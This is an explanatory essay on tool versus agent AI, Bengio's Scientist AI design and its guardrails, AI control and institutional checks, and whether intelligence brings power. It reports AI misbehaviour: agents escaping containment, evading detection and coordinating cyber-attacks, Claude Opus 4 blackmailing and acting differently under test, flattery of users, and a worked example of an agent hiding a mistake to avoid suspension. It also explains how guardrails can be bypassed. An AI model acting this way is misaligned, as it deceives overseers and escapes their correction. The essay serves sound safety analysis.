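One way to avoid training a system towards the wrong goal is to give it no goal. The system would know a great deal and answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Researchers were arguing about this idea by 2012, long before any program could answer questions on most subjects.

### The tool AI debate

That May, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the danger of AI with the wrong goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part where he argues that the institute had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who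 dislikes the route can ask for another. The program isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky pictured both agents and tools as two-step programs. Each first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it already has. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains the calculation to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and so could choose to write the version that explains. He expected the same of very advanced AI. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend how people should collect it.

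Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that an explanation affects the person who reads it, so someone has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. Asking for reasons doesn't help much, because the full reason for a chess program's move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky called the safe-sounding instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English" until someone can turn it into safe mathematics.

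The patient's case depends on a program that picks its words for their effect on the reader. Google Maps, by contrast, draws every route the same way, and a driver can take in the whole route at a glance. Nobody could take in a plan for a new drug that quickly, so the program would have to leave most of it out, and the omissions could change the user's decision. Karnofsky's tool is therefore most convincing for problems whose answers are easy to display.

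Yudkowsky also doubted that most software works as a tool. A computer moves data around in memory without a person's approval, and a car corrects a skid without the driver's. People notice the programs that consult them, but those are a small minority because human advice is usually too slow or not worth having.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would abandon tools even if tools were safe. His economic argument is that the person who approves each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a program takes a minute to prepare an order for office supplies and a manager takes another minute to approve it, so together they get through 30 orders an hour. If the program becomes ten times faster, each order still takes 66 seconds, and they get through about 55 an hour. Without the manager, the faster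 program could place 600. For this reason, the Knight Capital disaster didn't surprise Gwern. A firm that trades in fractions of a second can't have many people slowing it down, so when something goes wrong, its staff struggle to understand it in time.

He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the usual number of patients. And since an agent can always decline to act, the best possible agent should do at least as well as the best possible tool.

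This argument is weaker than the economic one. Gwern uses "action" so broadly that it includes a model's choice of which part of an image to examine. A system could make any number of these choices without affecting anything outside itself. Such choices are a reason to let a system direct its own thinking, which is much less alarming than letting it spend money.

### What developers built instead

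The LessWrong post *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* treats these claims as forecasts, and they now have a mixed record. Karnofsky's did well at first. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 became capable across many subjects mainly by learning to predict text, and they mostly returned answers for people to use or ignore. Nobody had to build a program that rewrote its own code, though many people in the debate had expected that this would be necessary.

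But developers also trained those chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. This brings back Yudkowsky's problem, since people may rate a flattering answer above a true one, and models do flatter their users. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this flattery as a present-day form of misalignment, because it can harm vulnerable people by confirming their dangerous beliefs or plans.

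Gwern's forecast has held up best. Companies connected the same models to software, accounts and budgets once the models were reliable enough to use them. Turning a tool into an agent took surprisingly little. Gwern had thought the idea of an agent emerging inside a tool was mostly theoretical, until OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 proved good at acting as an agent even though it had only learned to predict text. Agents haven't replaced tools, since plenty of people still use chatbots just to answer questions, but the same model now often does both jobs.

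Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, describes incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on a task, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated to pursue goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyber-attacks.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a very intelligent system meant to stay a tool. Its *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and its *inference machine* uses those theories to work out how probable an answer is. The system returns the probability and takes no other action.

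Suppose that several people in a town fall ill. The world model proposes two theories: a virus, with a probability of 0.8, and a contaminated well, with a probability of 0.2. It then turns out that all the patients live on one street. The probability of that is 0.05 if a virus is to blame and 0.5 if the well is, so the new probability of the well theory is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

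An official asks whether closing the well would stop the outbreak. If the probability that it would is 0.9 under the well theory and 0.1 under the virus theory, the inference machine's answer is 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1, or about 0.67. This averages over both theories, weighted by their probabilities, instead of relying only on the likelier one, so the answer reflects uncertainty about the cause. The official still has to decide whether to close the well.

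A language model can also output probabilities, so the difference has to come from training. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rely on two measures to keep the system from having goals.

One is *contextualisation*, which Bengio and colleagues propose so that Scientist AI can learn about goals without adopting any. An ordinary model trained on a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off learns to write sentences like the robot's, and may pick up something like the robot's wish to survive. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a certain author wrote those words on a certain date, and the system would have to explain why. Likewise, it would record that somebody made a factual claim and estimate separately whether the claim is true.

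The other is *consequence-invariant* training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and developers never reward it for what happens after people read its answers. It can predict that a forecast would cause a panic, but it gains nothing in training from causing or preventing one. This rules out training on users' ratings and also a subtler kind of feedback, in which developers release several versions and keep whichever best predicts the world it has influenced.

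### A theorem about dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous system by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with their safety checks, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If one in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

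They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 risky messages to each of them. If these 10,000 mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, which may not hold. A single blind spot, such as failing to recognise one kind of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the probability would then be 1 in 100 again. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a blind spot would be rare and that training wouldn't favour it, but nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Testers could refute a low value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that *R* was low.

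### Is it enough to remove one property?

Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness is enough to make an AI system safe, which is hard to dispute if the property is completely absent. A system has no reason to resist shutdown if it prefers no outcome to any other, and it cannot resist if nobody can see or hear its output.

But all three come in degrees, and nobody knows how little of each is safe. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, now describes its aim as limiting both affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. Limiting both is more cautious than limiting only one, and the caution is needed because a system that only answers questions can have a large effect on the world if enough people act on the answers. Google Maps, for example, has no goal for a city's traffic,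 but Gwern notes that when it sends drivers down the fastest route, their cars change the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the system could make predictions as if nobody would read them. This would remove any incentive to make the predictions come true, but it might also make them useless. For example, a road predicted to be clear could jam after a million drivers read the prediction.

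A system that takes its forecast's own effects into account can find more than one correct answer. Suppose that depositors stay calm if a trusted system puts a bank's probability of failure below 50 per cent, and the bank then has a 2 per cent chance of failing. If the forecast is 50 per cent or higher, they rush to withdraw, and the chance of failure rises to 95 per cent. A published forecast of either 2 or 95 per cent would therefore be accurate. An honest predictor has no basis for choosing between them, even though its choice could ruin the bank.

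In the 2026 design, an outer program called the *scaffold* makes this choice, following rules that people have written and checked. It might pick the answer with the lower predicted harm. This in effect gives the whole system the goal of avoiding bank failures. The predictor itself still has no goals, and people can read the rule and argue about it, which they can't easily do with a goal hidden inside a trained model. This is an improvement, though a smaller one than a system without any goals would have been.

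### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of the design, and experiments on other developers' models, but no trained Scientist AI.

In those experiments, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by switching some of the activity off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model to identify the sentence. The models came from the open Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, and all of them could do this easily, often without error. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes switch off activity during training and add noise when the model is in use, so a model that recognised the difference might behave well in training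 and differently afterwards. The experiments support LawZero's worries about existing models, but they don't test its alternative.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates the risk that another system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

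For now, the case for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. The 2026 paper lists what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished method, and it leaves testing to future work. It is too early to know how capable such a system would be, or whether it would have no goals.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent by writing a short program around it.

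1. Describe the situation and a goal, and ask how likely each possible next action is to achieve the goal.
2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
3. Add the result to the description.
4. Start again.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a bad actor could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal and keep feeding it the results of each action. They write that preventing this would require security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

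Building this loop doesn't change the predictor. Its estimates can be correct while the system as a whole deceives people. Suppose the goal is to keep an office supplied for a year, and the program has just overpaid a supplier. The predictor correctly puts the chance of success at 60 per cent if the program reports the mistake, because the manager might suspend it, and at 90 per cent if it doesn't. The loop picks the option with the higher chance, so the manager is never told. Avoiding suspension has become an instrumental goal, although nobody wrote it into the program and the predictor has no goals.

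To prevent this, a builder could also use the predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The system predicts what the patch would do and compares the predictions with safety limits before allowing the installation.

The 2026 design measures risk by the odds of harm, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. It divides the odds if the system acts by the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the action if the natural logarithm of the result reaches a threshold. If an action raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1/49. The logarithm is then ln(99/49), or about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the action.

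The guardrail would let smaller risks through, and they can build up. If ten actions each added 0.4 to the log-odds of harm, and the increases added together, the probability of harm would rise from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent without the guardrail blocking any of them. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a limit on the total risk. Their theorem doesn't cover agents that other people build around the predictor, and someone who wants an unguarded agent can leave the guardrail out.

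An agent of this kind still has one advantage over today's agents because its goal is written down. People can read a goal such as "keep the office supplied for a year" and add "and report all mistakes". They know what they have asked for, though they may still write a bad goal, as Wiener's bottle-factory owner did.

### Do hard problems require goals?

Some people think a system without goals could never become intelligent enough to be worth building. In an essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Hardly any of the sentences a machine could output in response to a hard question are good answers, so it has to search for one. A long search involves deciding what to look at, what to try next and when to give up. Gwern adds that a system which plans its own thinking might discover instrumental goals and act on them.

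Karnofsky replied that ordinary software runs powerful searches and only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, rejects many routes without controlling a car. A search for a proof or a chess move can also be very demanding without steering anything outside the computer, so the difficulty of a task alone doesn't show that a system must pursue goals in the world to do it.

The argument is stronger when the system needs new data. But Bengio and colleagues argue that even then, a predictor can design an experiment without running it. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. One test would come out positive half the time under either theory, so its result wouldn't help researchers choose between them. Another would come out positive 90 per cent of the time under one theory and 10 per cent under the other. Whatever the result of that test, one theory would then have a 90 per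 cent probability. The system can work this out by calculation alone and leave people to run the second test.

People may be too slow if a problem needs thousands of experiments, so Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to search databases, run simulations and use other software. A trained component could even choose these steps, if its only measure of success was how accurately the system answered the current question.

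Even accuracy could be a dangerous goal if a system pursued it by acting on the world. Gwern, drawing on Bostrom, points out that a world is easier to predict once you have simplified it or brought it under control. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this by having the system learn only from fixed data, so that it is never rewarded for changing anything. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor on the effects of its own actions. But that may be the most effective way to train a system for long practical jobs, and competitors will be free to use it.

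In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent system would be a single rational agent. He traced this assumption to an idealised model of human decision-makers. His alternative was a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task. Together they could complete a long project without any of them pursuing it from beginning to end. But someone would still have to divide up the work, and if Gwern's economic argument is right, companies would probably soon want to automate that job too.

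There is little direct evidence on how much agency helps with hard intellectual work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Being free to act for days evidently helped the agents with the engineering, but not with finding the ideas they needed to answer the questions.

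Those are only two projects, and a system without goals might have done no better. Models have since settled important questions in mathematics, where the answer can be a piece of text and the system needn't change anything in the world. These results support Karnofsky's view of search, but they don't show that LawZero's method would achieve as much, because developers usually train their best reasoning models by rewarding successful attempts. It is still unknown whether a system can reach that level by learning only to explain fixed data.

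### When people supply the goals

Even if LawZero succeeds, some people will want to use its system to do harm. The 2026 paper excludes this kind of misuse from its safety argument.

Carlsmith's argument was about systems that combine advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness. But a person could supply the planning and strategic awareness for a system that has only the capability. For example, a system might be superb at engineering, hacking and persuasion but never plan anything by itself, while an owner who wants power decides what it should do at each stage, when to act and when to hide. If the owner ends up in permanent control of everyone else, humanity has lost its power as completely as if the machine had taken it.

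Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, is a partial precedent. All the strategy came from people, most likely working for the United States and Israel, who chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning the attack.

Stuxnet is good evidence that a weapon doesn't need strategic awareness of its own, but not that it can do without goal-directedness altogether. Its makers couldn't guide it step by step inside the plant, so it had to recognise the right machines and act without them. Like a thermostat, it was goal-directed in the sense that it steered towards an outcome somebody had set.

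A defender of Carlsmith could object that the owner and the machine together have all three of his properties, so they form the kind of agent he warned about. This description seems right, and it preserves the claim that capability is dangerous only with goals, as long as the goals can be anywhere in the combined system. But the claim is then much less reassuring, because even if developers could build a machine without goals, its users would still have them.

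Whether the person or the model has the goals also matters in practice. The police can arrest a person, and a company can close a customer's account, but neither would change a goal that training had put into a model. A person who uses a machine to cause harm leaves messages and payments that investigators might find. One person can direct only a limited number of systems at once, whereas an autonomous system could run many copies of itself.

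That last limit is already weakening. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions. The group wanted an agent because it saved them labour. With a model that could only answer questions, they would have had to do far more themselves, at least until they wrote a program to prompt it repeatedly and act on its answers.

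Removing a model's goals gives some protection against misuse, mainly because misuse then takes longer. It does little to stop a person who needs only one good answer. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious users sometimes get dangerous knowledge out of current models despite their safety training, and Be Giant reports that AI systems can make cyber-attacks easier and give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

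Every powerful technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, but a single AI model could help with many kinds of attack, and anyone who obtains a copy can easily make another. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, has one use and is very hard to make. The people defending against AI-assisted attacks can use the same model, though.

Current agents can plan and carry out long tasks, so this danger now exists alongside the danger from autonomous systems. It once seemed likely to arrive well before the other, because models could do impressive work long before they could plan.

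### Can knowledge do harm by itself?

A discovery may be dangerous whatever kind of system makes it. Suppose an AI system found a fast way to break an old form of RSA, a widely used method for encrypting messages and signing documents. An RSA key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. In the old keys, this product has about 309 digits (1,024 bits), and the keys are secure only as long as nobody can find the two primes. Anyone who found them could read messages meant for the key's owner and forge the owner's signature.

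The keys would be just as weak whether the method came from an agent or from Scientist AI's answer to a question. The danger would come from the mathematics and the number of people who still rely on old keys.

Someone would still have to use the knowledge to forge a signature. It could also prevent harm if it led owners to replace their keys. Security experts have advised against 1,024-bit keys for more than a decade, so most of the risk would fall on owners who still haven't replaced theirs. The outcome would depend on whether these owners or the attackers acted first. A company can withdraw an agent's authority to spend money, but no one can take back knowledge of a weakness once attackers have it.

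Scientist AI's guardrail could refuse to release a result like this, but it would have to detect the danger in each separate answer. Returning only probabilities doesn't limit what a user can learn. Each confident yes or no can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to pick out one item from about a million, and each question might look harmless. A guardrail that tracked the whole conversation would do better, unless the user spread the questions over several accounts. It would also have to decide whether to answer an administrator who asks the same questions to find out which keys to replace.

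## Does intelligence bring power, or does power depend on granted authority?

A system that can break an encryption key might do a lot of damage or none, depending on what else it controls. Many people who expect AI to take power assume that an intelligent enough system could gain whatever other control it needed. Their critics reply that most power comes from other people, who can refuse to give it.

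### Stalin and the physicists

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues that intelligence brings power. It uses AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a more intelligent agent has more control over whatever its goals concern. If two agents of very different intelligence have incompatible goals, the more intelligent one will usually achieve its own.

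Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, recalls giving much the same definition in a conversation in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by that definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

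Intelligence can instead be defined as skill with abstract ideas. Physicists have a lot of this skill, but they don't run the world. Patel suggests that extreme power may be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height.

Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. His example is Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and it gives its president a lot of authority. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong intuitions about power because their designers removed nearly everything except strategic reasoning. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but says developers are mostly making models better at valuable tasks like coding, which he thinks have little to do with gaining power.

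Developers may not limit agents to tasks where power is rarely useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how an agent that keeps finding power useful for its tasks could come to want power for its own sake. An agent that writes code will rarely find power useful, but one that runs a business might find it useful every day.

Patel is right about the physicists, but intelligence could still matter a great deal. Suppose that power and intelligence both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4. Someone who is one in a million for power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Their intelligence would on average be

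0.4 × 4.75 = 1.9 standard deviations above average

which is an IQ of about 129. Roughly one person in 35 is at least that intelligent, so the most powerful people would hardly ever be the most intelligent. Yet in this imaginary population, people with one standard deviation more intelligence have 0.4 standard deviations more power on average.

A reader who replied to Patel's original post made a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma and a taste for risk matter too, but this doesn't make intelligence unimportant. Drawing conclusions about AI from differences between people is also risky, because people all fall within a narrow range of intelligence. A system far outside that range might gain much more power from its intelligence than these differences suggest, or hardly any more.

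### Individuals and groups

Patel's argument applies to individuals, and he thinks groups are different. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he writes that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a nation's average IQ strongly predicts how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The comparison between nations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise IQ scores.

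*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* similarly distinguishes what makes our species powerful from what makes one person powerful in a world that already has markets and governments. It also treats much of what we call charm as social intelligence, so a broad enough definition of intelligence would include some of a politician's advantages.

Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and that this is a better model than a single AI outthinking everyone. The same reader pointed out that this isn't reassuring. One AI system is already a group, because it can copy itself and share memories among the copies. AI systems can also communicate with each other more easily than with people.

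A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further and describes a hypothetical AI with thousands of near-identical copies that have a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. In human societies, these abilities usually belong to different people, so power tends to go to whoever is best placed to direct the others. A system with both could act without needing someone else to direct it.

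These replies assume that the copies would want the same thing. It is uncertain whether they would share goals that nobody trained into them, given how scattered models' errors become over long tasks. But copies working for one automated firm would all have the goal the firm gave them, which is enough for Patel's scenario.

### Can institutions stop capability from becoming power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to avoid the word "intelligence" in this argument. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) instead separates capability from power, which it defines as "the ability to modify one's environment". Our distant ancestors were biologically much like us, but only modern people can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools.

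Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and people then lose control of them. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping that a very powerful system won't try to harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and instead expect institutions to stop capable systems from becoming dangerously powerful.

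Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation won't let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Once a system is in use, its operators can audit it, monitor it, restrict it to the access its job requires, and set it to stop automatically if it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a person approving every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful rival.

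*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a purchasing agent that rewrote its own code would still have the same spending limit at the bank.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results, lost its licence, and was about to shut down when the essay was written. They think poor safety was a large part of why Cruise fell behind. They admit that social media turned out differently. People can usually tell whose product failed when a car crashes, but it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, so neither customers nor regulators did much about it.

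Narayanan and Kapoor's account doesn't fit MCAS and Robodebt well, because Boeing and the Australian government gave these systems authority that their performance hadn't justified. Institutions eventually withdrew that authority, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after great harm.

Early tests are also less informative if a system behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important but ordinary engineering problem. They point out that developers can use AI to detect it and can inspect a model's internals. They may be right, but their case then depends on detection keeping up with deception.

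They also leave out military AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that military power is zero-sum, meaning one side can gain it only at another's expense. A general who fears losing has a strong reason to skip the slow stages of testing.

### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre doesn't think institutions could control a superintelligent system. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) traces the race to build one to the assumption that intelligence equals power. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, he argues that the winner would not keep the power. A tool gives power to its user, but as systems become more intelligent, general and autonomous, they increasingly absorb it.

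Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write about loss of control at length rarely say what control is. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* is an exception. It says control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons why people couldn't have this kind of control over a superintelligence.

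- The system might resist, and it would be faster and better at strategy than the people trying to control it.
- Even a system that wanted what we want would think too quickly and in too much depth for us to follow, so our control would mean little.
- Companies and countries are competing, which pushes them to delegate more and to take less care. Systems might also spread by themselves.

He illustrates the difference in speed with a human chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of the staff at a fast-growing company. While the executive spends an hour reading a report, the staff do 50 hours of work, and in an eight-hour day they do ten working weeks' worth. Even if every employee is loyal, the executive has to rely on their summaries and can only review decisions that the company acted on long ago.

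Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the comparison because they think people with AI assistance can keep up with AI systems. They see no useful sense in which an AI system is more intelligent than people who use AI. They argue that few tasks require superhuman speed, and that engineers can build narrow automatic tools for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor.

The slow executive could therefore employ auditors who work as fast as the staff. The executive would have to trust them, but an auditor that checks for a few forbidden actions can be much simpler than the employees it watches. At Knight Capital, software that only compared positions with the $2 million limit could have stopped the router. Such checks work when people can say in advance what to forbid. They work much less well for advice, because nobody can write a simple rule that catches every persuasive but bad recommendation,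 and an executive who depends on summaries may act on many of them.

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre concedes that people might in theory keep control by building formally verified systems, whose safety properties they can prove mathematically, and expanding their capability slowly. He thinks developers would have to reverse their current approach almost completely to do this. His argument is about systems far more capable than people, so the failures of current agents support it only indirectly.

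### Three routes to power

These arguments are partly about different ways of gaining power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes legitimate means, deception and force. For a system that works inside an organisation, it is more useful to ask how it came to control something:

- People gave it authority.
- It influenced people who have authority, by persuading, deceiving or threatening them.
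- It took access without permission, for instance by breaking into a computer.

Intelligence matters less when people grant a system power than when it has to gain power itself, because people can give authority to a very stupid system. *Trust and Cooperation* argues that the real threat is "super-power" rather than superintelligence, because an AI much less intelligent than a human could be catastrophic if someone put it in control of nuclear weapons.

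Influencing people requires some understanding of them and an opportunity. Claude Opus 4 had both in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, though it had no authority over the engineer.

Getting into a computer system without permission mostly requires technical skill. Anyone who can exploit a program's security flaw can get in, whether or not they are trusted. Patel's argument overlooks this, because he treats coding as having little to do with power, but breaking into computers requires coding skill. Mythos 5 combined technical work with influence when it tried to get malicious code approved.

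| Argument | Authority that people grant | Influence over people with authority | Access without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | The main source of power, along with trust | Winning cooperation matters more than clever scheming | Not discussed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations grant it slowly, after tests | AI won't greatly outdo trained people at persuading others against their own interests | Cyber-security and defensive uses of AI keep it in check |
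| *Control Inversion* | Competition pushes people to hand over too much | Systems could deceive people and out-plan them | Systems could spread by themselves |

Patel could reply that stolen access rarely lasts. A bank can freeze stolen money, and a company can replace a stolen password once it notices the theft. Even a thief needs other people to accept the money. This seems right for a system that needs human cooperation to do anything in the physical world. According to the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, machines have long been able to do physical work and mainly lacked the intelligence to understand the world. If so, the need for human cooperation will offer less protection as factories and laboratories need fewer people.

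*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) proposes a concept that could cover every route, *power-intelligence*, which is an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a poor guide to danger because the usual idea of AGI ignores how other agents affect what a system can do. A system that negotiates brilliantly might have a lot of influence in a market where its opponents can't tell when it is bluffing, but very little where a committee reviews every contract.

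To count as dangerous under this definition, an AI must have high power-intelligence and be in a situation that might give it an incentive to harm others. The paper therefore examines relations such as competition, dependence and complementarity. For example, a system that depends on its operators for electricity has a reason to keep them in business, but one that competes with them for electricity may not.

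This avoids Patel's puzzle, since Stalin can have enormous power-intelligence without being a great abstract thinker. But a high score wouldn't show whether a system's influence came from its own skill or from what people had given it, which anyone trying to reduce the danger would need to know.

### Losing power by giving it away

Granting authority to AI systems could be enough to disempower people, even if no system deceived anyone or broke into anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through a long series of small improvements in AI.

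In their account, people influence the economy, culture and governments deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also just by taking part, because these systems need them. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens healthy and at work, and can't ignore a general strike. If automated firms paid nearly all the tax, the government would have less reason to care about its citizens' health or a strike. Citizens could still vote, but they would lose much of their influence between elections.

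Nobody has to intend this, and each step can make sense for the people who take it. Suppose that ten rival companies each make a profit of 100. A company that hands its decisions to AI gains 5 but costs every company in the industry, including itself, 1, perhaps because there are fewer experienced managers to hire. Whatever the others do, it comes out 5 − 1 = 4 ahead. If all ten do it, each makes

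100 + 5 − 10 = 95

which is less than they started with. A company that took its decisions back alone would make only 91, so all ten would have to act together, or a government would have to make them.

The transfer of decisions to AI may be hard to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AI agents working alone. A manager who approves whatever the assistant recommends still has the title and the formal authority. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, even Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, expects it to take over most of the decisions that a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook makes.

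Even a large transfer of authority can be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Temporarily depending on AI or delegating to it doesn't qualify. The ten companies could still recover if a government could order them all to take their decisions back and enough people remembered how to make those decisions. Recovery would be much harder if the government depended on the same systems or the last experienced managers had retired.

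Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. He argues that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be historically unusual. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They may even react to what they expect AI to do, as depositors react to a forecast about their bank. He therefore expects reversals and conflict rather than a smooth decline, and thinks the most serious disruption might come from people's anticipation of superintelligence.

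Jedlička is surely right that people would resist losing control, but they would have to notice the loss first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority. People would also need leverage, and a strike is useless once nobody needs the strikers' work. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, when the danger is hardest to see.

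Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will avoid ceding too much control to AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That incentive should guard against errors that cost the company money, but it would do little about a system that serves its owner very well while making everyone else less necessary.

### What would settle the argument?

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two testable predictions is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought people anywhere near the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with modern training and tools, and that forecasting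 isn't like chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage.

A tie between AI systems and a team of professional forecasters wouldn't settle this, because both might be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, or the AI systems might be on course to overtake the forecasters. If AI systems took a clear and lasting lead, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about one of the two areas they chose.

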